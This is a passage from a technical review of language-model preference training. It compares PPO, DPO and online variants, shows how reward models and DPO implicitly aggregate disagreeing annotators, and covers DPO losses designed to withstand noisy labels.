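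On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. Against online DPO, which adds a reward model and fresh responses to DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%. A separate reward model, which Xu and colleagues used only for evaluation, gave average scores of 0.611 to DPO, 0.678 to online DPO and 0.718 to PPO. By these scores, online DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO, while GPT-4's judgments suggest it closed only about a third. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the difference between PPO and the DPO loss.

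### Coding tests and the tuning of PPO

Xu and colleagues got their most dramatic results on programming problems, where they used no learned reward model. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. These results are therefore evidence about reinforcement learning, but not about whether reward models help with human labels.

On APPS, a collection of programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model initially solved 38.6% of introductory problems and 3.9% of competition problems within five attempts. PPO raised these shares to 44.4% and 9.1%, while online DPO lowered them to 34.2% and 3.7%. On the harder CodeContest problems, the starting model solved 15.2%. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while online DPO lowered it to 3.2% and plain DPO to zero. The plain DPO model had started to write meaningless snippets of code.

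The labels for online DPO were almost perfect here, so even a very good judge doesn't guarantee that the DPO loss will work. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* mentions one possible reason, that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward. The data were also only partly fresh, because Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response when the model could not solve an APPS problem. PPO brought no improvement on APPS with a 7-billion-parameter model, so its advantage was not universal.

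PPO also needed careful tuning. With a batch size of 64 and a basic setup, PPO lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. To reach 44.4%, Xu and colleagues had to normalise the learning signal, use much larger batches, and let the reference model slowly follow the policy.

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did better than PPO. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still cites that result as evidence that PPO is the weaker method. Shi and colleagues attribute it to a weak reward model, but the coding results make poor tuning of PPO a plausible cause too. Tuning probably matters less for chat than for code, because the same changes raised PPO's average score on HH-RLHF only from 0.706 to 0.718. Poor tuning can also hurt DPO. Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time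 on its settings, found that a low learning rate helped considerably, and got much better results from DPO than earlier papers had.

### A small lead on eleven benchmarks

PPO's lead is much smaller in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which compares the two on five preference datasets. The researchers started from Tulu 2, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and gave both methods the same labelled pairs, up to about 61,000 from each dataset. These are the average scores on eleven benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and following instructions:

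| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset mattered far more, since DPO's score differed by 6.3 points between the best and worst datasets. PPO's lead was smallest on HH-RLHF, which has many doubtful labels. If reward models protected policies from noise, one might expect the lead to be largest where labels are noisiest. This is only weak evidence against the buffer view, because there were just five datasets and they differ in many other ways.

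The average also combines some large differences. PPO did better than DPO by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, but worse by 2.5 on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose voters seem to prefer more toxic answers. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety scores were slightly lower than DPO's on average. Training on the Chatbot Arena votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO, so PPO apparently learned less of the voters' bias. An underfitted reward model would have that effect, but so would a policy that moved less from its starting point.

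The size of PPO's lead over DPO also depends on how researchers measure quality. PPO scored 3.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares whole answers, but the two were nearly level on instruction following overall. This may partly explain why Xu and colleagues, who had GPT-4 compare answers, found a clear lead for PPO on HH-RLHF, while the benchmark average shows almost none.

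If PPO's advantage came mainly from the reward model, a better reward model should increase it. The researchers tested this by replacing their 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion parameters. In best-of-16, the larger reward model nearly doubled the improvement over the starting model, from 5.8 to 10.3 points. But when used in PPO, it raised the policy's average score only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another 13-billion-parameter reward model, trained on more varied data, scored 79.8% on RewardBench, compared with 61.0% for the original, but the policy trained against it averaged 61.6, slightly below the original policy's 62.2. So PPO gained only a small part of the benefit that a better reward model could offer.

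Reward models were more useful when the researchers chose PPO's unlabelled prompts to suit the task. With prompts from the GSM8K training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the share of problems solved rose from 46% to 62%. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with the GSM8K prompts than with UltraFeedback's own, probably because it could not judge the new answers well enough. Adding mathematics and code prompts to a general mixture didn't help overall either. With Llama 3 8B, it lowered the average to 58.9, below the starting model's 61.3. Extending human judgments to new prompts therefore depended on whether the reward model could judge the answers.

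### Fresh and stale responses with the same labels

To find out whether freshness matters by itself, researchers can keep the reward model's labels and change when the policy sees them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, did this with a 770-million-parameter policy and Azar and colleagues' IPO loss. They first had a gold model with 11 billion parameters relabel four public datasets. In the offline version, the policy trained on these pairs. In the online version, a preference model learned from the same pairs, then labelled the policy's new responses throughout training. (A preference model reads both responses together and predicts which one wins.)

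Both versions eventually over-optimised, but the online version reached a higher peak on all four datasets and was generally better at the same KL divergence. The gap was large for summaries and helpfulness, and smaller for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, so tuning can't explain the online version's advantage.

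This comparison still adds a judge and fresh responses at the same time. To separate them, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair from the online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Keeping the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. With the order shuffled, the policy learned from the same responses and the same judge's labels, but usually not at the point in training when it would have written those responses itself. This was hardly better than ordinary offline training on three of the datasets, but it closed most of the gap to online training on Chatbot Arena.

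So a large set of responses labelled by a reward model usually isn't enough. The policy also needs to train on them while they still resemble its current outputs. They can be slightly out of date, because a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues took pairs of responses from the finished online policy, which performed very well, and had the gold model label them. These responses were better than those in the original data, and the labels contained none of the learned judge's mistakes. Yet a policy trained offline on these pairs was only slightly better than the starting model. Training on pairs from a model close to the starting model worked much better. Using larger policies also did not close the gap between online and offline training.

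This is the strongest evidence that fresh samples matter in their own right. The gold model's labels counted as correct by definition, so noise filtering can't explain the result. The online run still needed a judge, so the result doesn't show that one is unnecessary.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the value of fresh responses depends on how far the policy has to move. They trained policies with PPO against a learned reward model and varied how many responses the policy wrote before training on them. With a large batch, the policy has changed by the time it trains on the last responses, so these are slightly out of date.

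In one task, the best response was the shortest possible, which the reference model rarely wrote. Policies trained on fresher responses learned this faster and ended up with shorter answers. In another task, the best length was the dataset's average, which the reference model already produced often, and freshness made almost no difference. Freshness mattered most when the researchers made short responses the goal and also cut 95% of the responses in the preference data to unusual lengths, so that the data no longer resembled the reference model's writing. Fresher responses also improved the results of two other training algorithms on AlpacaFarm, a more realistic set of instructions, as measured by a gold reward model.

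This may help explain why PPO's lead varies so much between studies. Xu and colleagues' starting model gave safe answers only 41.6% of the time, so it had a lot of room to improve. Tulu 2 already had a safety score of 91.8 and was a good general assistant, so there was much less that training on fresh responses could improve.

### Fresh responses without an explicit reward model

HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, uses fresh responses without labelling or scoring them. It trains on the old preference pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty, which uses new responses from the policy only to estimate how far the policy has drifted from the reference model.

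The researchers tested HyPO on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge and three random seeds:

| Policy | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO divergence | HyPO divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

A gain of 4 to 6 points without a reward model or any new labels is substantial, although the win rates varied by about 2 points between seeds. HyPO still did worse than PPO did in earlier experiments with a similar setup, so controlling the drift explains part of PPO's advantage on these summaries but not all of it.

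With Llama 3 8B and chat data, HyPO's advantage over DPO came partly from not making the model worse. DPO lowered the starting model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. Both methods raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO.

Another option is to let the DPO policy judge new responses through its implicit reward. Lin and colleagues compared this with an explicit reward model in two rounds of online DPO. Both judges learned from UltraFeedback and started from Gemma-2B. The researchers measured how often the final policy beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, again with a correction for length:

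| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.9% |
| Plain DPO | 10.1% |
| Online DPO, implicit reward as judge | 11.1% |
| Online DPO, explicit reward as judge | 13.9% |

Fresh responses added 1 point with the implicit reward and nearly 4 with the explicit one. Both policies started from the same model and were trained the same way, so the 2.7-point difference comes from which reward scored the responses. This is the most direct evidence that an explicit reward model improves the policy beyond making fresh responses usable. But it comes from one small model on one benchmark, and almost all the improvement came in the first round.

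The advantage is consistent with Lin and colleagues' earlier finding, for the same kind of model, that explicit rewards are more accurate on unfamiliar responses. Both rounds also used prompts that were not in the reward models' training data, so both the prompts and the responses were new to these models.

### The same labels, starting model and optimiser

Swamy and colleagues used DPO with the same settings for both offline and online training, which rules out PPO as an explanation. They trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected responses.

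Online DPO beat plain DPO by 10 to 12 points, and it also improved a policy that had already been trained with plain DPO. The human labels evidently contained useful information that one pass of DPO had not extracted.

The researchers tested several explanations:

- The policy might only need more training. But a second pass of plain DPO, with as many steps as the extra online round, did not do as well.
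- Online training might exploit some weakness of GPT-4o as a judge. The researchers therefore also measured how well the policy fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for straying from the reference model. The extra online round improved this measure too.
- The KL penalty might work better online. But every run used DPO's usual form of regularisation, and HyPO's explicit penalty had not closed the whole gap to online methods.
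- Extra samples might make the optimisation easier, even if they add no information. To test this, the researchers added prompts from the fine-tuning data and nearly tripled the number of online pairs. The win rate barely changed.
- The reward model might benefit more than the policy from a variety of training data. But an online round still improved the DPO policy when all the training pairs came from a single model.

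The test with extra prompts is less decisive than it may seem, since the original prompts could already have provided all the samples the policy needed. Swamy and colleagues also use the data-processing argument to doubt that fresh samples have any value of their own. But Tang and colleagues' shuffled data show that the usefulness of the same labelled pairs can depend heavily on when the policy sees them. Swamy and colleagues' explanation, that judging summaries is simpler than writing them, could well be true even if fresh samples do have value of their own, since a judge that is easier to learn would also make those samples more useful.

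The last test in the list is the most informative about the buffer view. The fine-tuned starting model wrote all the summaries for this dataset, and GPT-4o labelled them. Online DPO from that same starting model, with a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels, did about as well as plain DPO.

In effect, both policies learned from summaries by the same model, one using GPT-4o's labels and the other using the reward model's. If the reward model had removed many mistakes, its labels should have produced a better policy. Training on its labels did improve the results when it labelled summaries by the DPO policy, which had shifted away from the original data. The reward model was useful here because it could judge summaries that nobody had labelled, and there was no sign that it produced cleaner labels for the kind of summaries already in the data.

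This test of filtering is imperfect. GPT-4o's labels may be more consistent than those of hurried human workers, which would leave less noise to remove. Each online pair was also the best and worst of 25 summaries, while each original pair was just two samples. Flipping some of GPT-4o's labels would make the test more informative.

### Larger models and recent practice

Most of these comparisons date from 2024, and the policies trained on learned rewards had at most 13 billion parameters. Later papers mostly accept that online training often gives better results, but don't agree that it is always worthwhile. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts the advantage but still argues for more work on offline methods, especially ones that go beyond the original DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents online DPO as a compromise that needs a reward model but not the extra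 network that PPO trains to predict future rewards.

Cost matters even more for AI agents, which may take many steps to finish a task. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses plain DPO to train a research agent because online reinforcement learning was too expensive. The fine-tuned starting model makes several attempts at each task, and each of the two highest-scoring attempts is paired with each of the two lowest-scoring ones, for about 21,000 pairs in total. The policy starts with pairs of its own attempts, the kind of offline data that worked best for Tang and colleagues, but it never trains on attempts from later in its training.

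## When disagreement between annotators is not error

Averaging out independent errors works because the annotators are all trying to report the same right answer. When annotators want different things, there is no single right answer, but a model that gives each response one score still has to combine their preferences. Reward model training and DPO both do this with a voting rule that their users probably never chose.

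### A vote on three responses

Suppose 55% of annotators rank response A over B and B over C, while 45% rank B over C and C over A. Everyone labels every pair according to their own ranking, without mistakes. Then 55% of annotators prefer A to both B and C, and all of them prefer B to C.

Now fit a Bradley–Terry model in which each response has its own free score and every pair appears equally often. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives, for every response y,

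Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z P(y beats z)

where z runs over the other responses. The predicted win shares of each response therefore add up to the same total as the observed ones. B's observed shares sum to 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45, A's to 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, and C's to 0.45 + 0 = 0.45. A higher total requires a higher score, so B comes first. The fitted scores put B 0.53 above A and A 0.99 above C. The model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

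In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average share of wins, a voting rule known as the Borda count, whenever the labels depend on something missing from the model's input. They call this missing information hidden context, and the annotator's identity is one example. The Borda ranking also matches the order of people's average utilities if the hidden context only adds independent noise with the same distribution for every response, but differences in what people want rarely take that form.

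Dropping the reward model does not avoid the problem. DPO gives the same order because it minimises the same loss and an unrestricted policy can produce any set of reward differences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with unlimited data, the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. In the example, the implicit rewards of B and A also differ by 0.53. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of B against A by about 200, the same factor as in the best policy for the explicit reward.

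B may well be the better answer, since it is everyone's first or second choice and 45% rank A last. But the labels don't show how strongly each annotator prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In their hypothetical example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from well-off families and prefer answers without information on Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore removes this information, although poorer students need it badly.

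The winning option can also be a compromise that pleases hardly anyone. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one. But if each group chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time and wins the Borda count.

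### How data collection can change the winner

The Borda count depends on which responses people see. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the developer samples both responses in each pair independently, and A and B are equally common. If C makes up less than 10% of the samples, A overtakes B, even though no one's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 20% of them and the top option in 9%.

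Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that language models often write many near-copies of the same answer. Extra copies of C would help B here, because everyone prefers B to C.

Many developers try to remove noise by taking the majority vote on each pair before training. In the example, this counts A's 55–45 win over B as a full win, which reverses the order of A and B in either pipeline and puts A first. Halpern and colleagues identify the resulting rule as Copeland's, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win.

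Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can exploit the Borda count too. If the 55% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, their first choice, A, would win with 1.10, ahead of C with 1.00 and B with 0.90.

### Contested pairs in real datasets

Zhang and colleagues recovered the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% and 24% of pairs, respectively. They left out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. They then read samples of these pairs and inferred the causes without asking the annotators, so the following percentages are rough. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as style, complexity or an unclear prompt. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in a response were a factor in 14% and 24%.

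Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to see whether they would give contested pairs smaller score gaps. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's ratings, which run from 1 to 5, from merged labels. Its average gaps on new pairs were:

| Annotators' votes | Score gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed on the better response | 1.57 |
| Disagreed | 1.22 |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences both ways | 1.34 |
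| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |

The model therefore scored strongly contested pairs much more like clear wins than like ties.

Training on every annotator's label did not make a small reward gap a reliable sign of disagreement, although an even split should produce a gap of zero. The researchers tested whether small gaps could identify strongly contested pairs, using AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Bradley–Terry models trained on merged labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, while those trained on every label scored 0.44 and 0.49. All four scores are below 0.5, so the gaps were, if anything, slightly larger on contested pairs.

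One possible reason, suggested by the vote on A, B and C, is that comparisons with C force a sizeable gap between two responses that split people almost evenly. A reward model may also learn that longer answers usually win without learning when people disagree about length. Zhang and colleagues did not test DPO policies, but it would be surprising if those behaved very differently.

### Telling mistakes from lasting disagreement

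Some split votes come from inconsistent annotators or different readings of the question rather than different values. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. They add that annotators may understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as comforting. A consistency check won't find this problem because each annotator's labels are consistent, and clearer instructions may be a better remedy than separate models.

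An anonymous vote on each pair cannot settle which kind of disagreement it is. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a 50–50 split is equally compatible with people answering at random, two camps with firm opposite views, and people who would all have declared a tie if the form had allowed it. Letting people abstain reveals the ties. Asking the same person twice reveals the camps, because

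(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement of one person with themselves) = τ/2

where τ measures how much people's underlying preferences differ. Two firm camps of equal size give 50% − 0% and τ = 1. Random answers give 50% − 50% and τ = 0. The formula assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the person's views, so annotators who remember what they clicked would make disagreement look more lasting than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data.

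*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses group membership instead of repeated questions. Its Bayesian model assumes that each group has one true label for every item. Annotators give either their group's label or a "spam" label unrelated to it, and the model estimates how often each annotator gives spam labels. In a simulation with 150 annotators, a minority of 20% and five labels per item, the estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes one true label for everybody. Accuracy on the minority's labels fell by about 4% on average as the spam rate rose from zero to 25%.

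The simulated annotators behaved just as NUTMEG assumes, so the test favoured it. Members of real groups also disagree with each other, and NUTMEG would treat that disagreement as spam. Ivey and colleagues designed it for tasks such as labelling toxic text, and most preference datasets have too few labels per pair to use it in the same way. Where it works, its cleaned labels could train a reward model or a DPO policy for each group.

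### Rewards that include a spread

A reward model can represent disagreement by predicting a distribution of scores. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' simplest version, each response has a mean score m and a spread s, and

P(y₁ beats y₂) = Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They trained such models on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share of variation in scores that the text accounted for was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for both together. The models had detected the conflict without any record of which instructions the annotators followed.

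A developer can then decide how cautiously to use the scores. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model that predicted probabilities for a set of possible scores made this mistake 32% of the time when the researchers used its average score, and 13% when they used its first percentile. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train policies on these scores.

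Distributional models are also somewhat better at finding contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues' versions reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and up to 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with little or no loss of accuracy. But a normal distribution has one peak, so it cannot represent two camps of annotators. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows several peaks and reports that distributions with more than one peak become more common as human ratings diverge.

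Comparisons alone do not determine the size of the spread, because doubling every m and every s leaves all the predictions unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points this out and adds labels for whether each response passes a low and a high quality threshold. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way on MultiPref reached between 78% and 82% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 73% for the same kind of model without the thresholds and 72% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on all the votes. But the threshold labels came from a strong existing reward model or from DeepSeek models, so some of the gain may be due to the extra supervision.

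Fang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO. The Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes soon led to over-optimisation, but the one trained on vote shares largely avoided it. This is some evidence that reducing votes to a majority label discards useful information. However, a single gold reward model scored the policies, so the experiment does not show whether they served different groups better.

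### Group-aware direct training

Direct methods can model annotators too. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each annotator k a number θ_k for how much they favour a chosen feature, such as length, and add it to DPO's margin:

−log σ(implicit reward margin + θ_k(δ⁺ − δ⁻))

Here δ is 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for one without it. If an annotator who likes long answers chooses a long answer, their bias accounts for part of the choice and the policy learns less from it.

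The researchers tested this on responses signed with men's and women's names, using simulated annotators who mostly favoured the women's. Plain DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from about 50% to 96%, and BA-DPO removed 89–95% of that shift. With real annotators from MultiPref, BA-DPO removed about half of the length DPO had added.

The labels determine each annotator's bias θ_k only relative to the others. If every θ_k rises by the same amount and the policy's reward for the feature falls to match, the predictions don't change. So the data cannot show, for example, whether long answers are better or all the annotators are biased towards them. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature as common as it is in the reference model, but a developer can set a different target.

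Finding groups automatically is harder. EM-DPO alternates between guessing which group each annotator belongs to and training a policy for each group. In Ferrara and colleagues' test with three groups of 20 simulated annotators, it put 54 to 58 of the 60 into one group.

Shirali and colleagues prove a more basic limit. It applies when there are more than three user types, one member of every type labels each pair, and the aim is a single policy with the best average reward. Any direct loss that reliably finds this policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. With four types that each choose either response half the time, that would leave one pair in eight. Shirali and colleagues instead suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, relabeling the pairs and then running DPO.

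They also compared both kinds of reward on HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. With anonymous labels, the explicit reward agreed with the types' average reward on 89.6% of test pairs and DPO's implicit reward on 67.4%. With labels on which all three types agreed, the figures were 93.9% and 71.7%. Using an explicit reward therefore improved agreement far more than using the unanimous labels did, perhaps because length is easy for a reward model to learn.

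### One score or several

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-training objective, direct or not, contains a rule for collective decisions. An ordinary reward model does little to expose that rule. Before training a policy, a developer can see that B scores above A, but not that 55% of people would object. Halpern and colleagues likewise criticize compressing conflicting judgments into one number.

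Using a separate reward model for each group is an improvement. In the example, one model would rank A first and the other would rank it last, so the conflict would be obvious. The developer could then weight the groups equally, protect whichever group is worse off, or change the weights later without collecting new labels. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) makes this more efficient by fitting a small set of shared reward functions and giving each annotator their own weights on them. These personal reward models act as a jury. New weights take effect immediately with best-of-N, while a trained policy needs retraining.

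A developer could do much the same by training one DPO policy per group and averaging the policies' implicit rewards. But that requires storing a full policy for each group, and implicit rewards often judge chat answers less accurately than reward models do. The advantage of reward models here is thus mostly in storage and accuracy, and it comes from having several of them.

A policy can also be trained without scores. Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues describe, trains a policy to win as many comparisons as possible against its toughest opponent. Without a KL penalty, the policy would always choose A in the example, because A beats both alternatives. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would randomize among the three. This method still requires a model of which response people prefer, but that model doesn't have to give each response a single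 score.

Modelling groups or individual annotators usually requires a record of who gave each label. Ferrara and colleagues describe MultiPref as one of the few public preference datasets that have one.

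## How direct pipelines make up for the missing reward model

A developer who drops the reward model still has to deal with wrong labels and with responses that nobody has compared. Some developers change the DPO loss so that wrong labels do less harm, and others clean the data first. Many bring back a reward model to filter or label the training pairs, but not for reinforcement learning.

### Two corrections for a known flip rate

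Let m be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The plain DPO loss is L(m) = −log σ(m), and the loss on the same pair with its label reversed is L(−m), which equals L(m) + m. Suppose the developer believes a share ε of the labels are reversed.

Conservative DPO treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε, a technique known as label smoothing. Its loss is

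(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = L(m) + εm

*Provably Robust DPO* subtracts the loss on the reversed label instead, and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε) = L(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε)

The two corrections therefore push in opposite directions. For a pair whose correct label gives a margin of 0.5, the losses at ε = 0.2 are:

| Loss | Label correct (80% of the time) | Label reversed (20%) | Average |
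|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Conservative | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Debiased | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.47 |

The debiased loss averages 0.47, the same as plain DPO's loss with a correct label. With enough data, minimising the debiased loss should lead to the same policy as training on clean labels.

Conservative DPO stops a single label from pushing the policy forever. At ε = 0.2, the loss on one label is lowest at a reward gap of 1.39, whereas plain DPO keeps widening the gap. Conservative DPO thus keeps the gap finite, an effect that Azar and colleagues credit to an underfitted reward model. However, it doesn't undo the noise. With an 80% preference and 20% of labels flipped, it learns a gap of 0.44, which is further from the true 1.39 than plain DPO's 0.75.

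The debiased loss has the opposite weakness. If the labels on a pair agree more than 1 − ε of the time, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows. A pair with only one label always meets this condition, so a network that can memorise individual pairs will widen their margins even more aggressively than under plain DPO. The correction works only if the network averages over many similar pairs or if training stops early.

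It also needs a good estimate of ε. From an observed share s of labels favouring a response, the debiased loss infers a true preference of (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε). In the example s is 0.68, and different guesses about ε give:

| Assumed flip rate | Inferred preference | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.725 | 0.97 |
| 20% (correct) | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 40% | 1.40, which is impossible | no finite value |

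Overestimating the noise is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it. Even a correct ε causes problems near 0.5, because the correction divides by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.45, the losses for the pair with a margin of 0.5 are −1.8 with a correct label and 3.2 with a reversed one. At 0.49, they are about −12 and 13. The expected loss is still 0.47, but a developer would need a very large number of pairs for the sample average to come close to it.

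Developers have to tune ε. The paper that introduced the debiased loss tested values from 0.1 to 0.4 on HH-RLHF and got the best ranking accuracy with 0.1, although others estimate that 25–30% of that dataset's labels are wrong. The tuned value is probably a poor measure of the noise, because real errors aren't all random and ranking accuracy ignores the size of the reward gaps, which is mainly what ε changes.

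In the film-review experiment with 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO earned an average reward of 0.88, conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, earned 0.83, and the debiased loss earned 0.99. Label smoothing did help the pipeline with an explicit reward model, raising its reward from 0.78 to 0.87. On HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the improvement in win rate over the starting model was 46% with plain DPO, 39% with conservative DPO and 51% with the debiased loss. Debiasing looks better in both tests, but it was designed for labels flipped uniformly at random at a known rate, as they were in the film-review experiment.

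### Training against the worst case

A developer who doesn't know the flip rate can use distributionally robust optimisation, which means choosing a range of possible preferences and training against the least favourable one. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) applies this to DPO in a method called Dr. DPO. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that earlier robust versions are too cautious because they also guard against unlikely prompts and responses. Their method, DPO-PRO, treats only the preferences as uncertain.

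DPO-PRO starts from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first response in a pair. It then considers every probability within

q ± √(ρq(1 − q))

and trains on the one that gives the policy the highest loss. The number ρ sets the width of the range. At ρ = 0.1, an estimate of 0.7 becomes a range from about 0.56 to 0.84. The policy does best by assuming the lower end, so it aims for a margin of 0.22 rather than 0.85. If the range includes 0.5, the best margin is zero, and the pair gives the policy no reason to depart from the reference model. At this ρ, that happens whenever q lies between about 0.35 and 0.65.

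DPO-PRO needs a graded estimate of q to protect against noisy labels. The estimate can come from several human votes, repeated questions to an AI judge, or a reward model's scores. The most common kind of human dataset has only one label per comparison, so q is 0 or 1, the range has no width, and DPO-PRO is the same as plain DPO unless the developer smooths the labels first.

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on a public health problem. A charity that supports pregnant women and new mothers by phone can make only a limited number of live calls each week. Given a priority such as reaching young, low-income women, a language model writes a reward function that determines who gets the calls. Whether that function is any good becomes clear only from simulating the resulting calls, so preferences between functions are hard to judge. GPT-4o-mini compared the simulated outcomes for each pair ten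 times, which supplied q. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 9,500 pairs and measured how often its functions beat those in the training data:

| Noise | Plain DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| 30% | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

Without noise, DPO-PRO's caution put it 20 points behind. With noise, it led by 19. Oddly, its win rate rose by 29 points when the labels became worse, and Dr. DPO's rose by 15. Noise can't add information, so either results vary a lot between runs or learning less from these labels was an advantage. The noise mixed each q with its opposite, so even a unanimous judgment became 0.7, and DPO-PRO would then hardly have moved the policy. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

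The case for DPO-PRO is fairly weak so far. On UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, plain DPO did slightly better than the best version of DPO-PRO both without noise (43.8% against 43.2%) and at 30% noise (36.2% against 35.2%). DPO-PRO was ahead only at 60% noise, by about 2 points. At that level most of the preferences are reversed, so any method that learns less from them should do better.

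### A flip rate for each pair

A single flip rate for a whole dataset isn't realistic, because some pairs are harder to judge than others. FA-DPO, the method that *When Human Preferences Flip* proposes, estimates a separate flip rate ε for each pair and uses the loss

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]

A small logistic model predicts ε from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. After a warm-up, training alternates between this model and the policy.

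The loss changes which labels matter most. Plain DPO gives a pair the weight σ(−m), so it learns most from labels that the policy strongly contradicts. FA-DPO multiplies this weight by

(1 − 2ε)σ(m) / [(1 − 2ε)σ(m) + ε]

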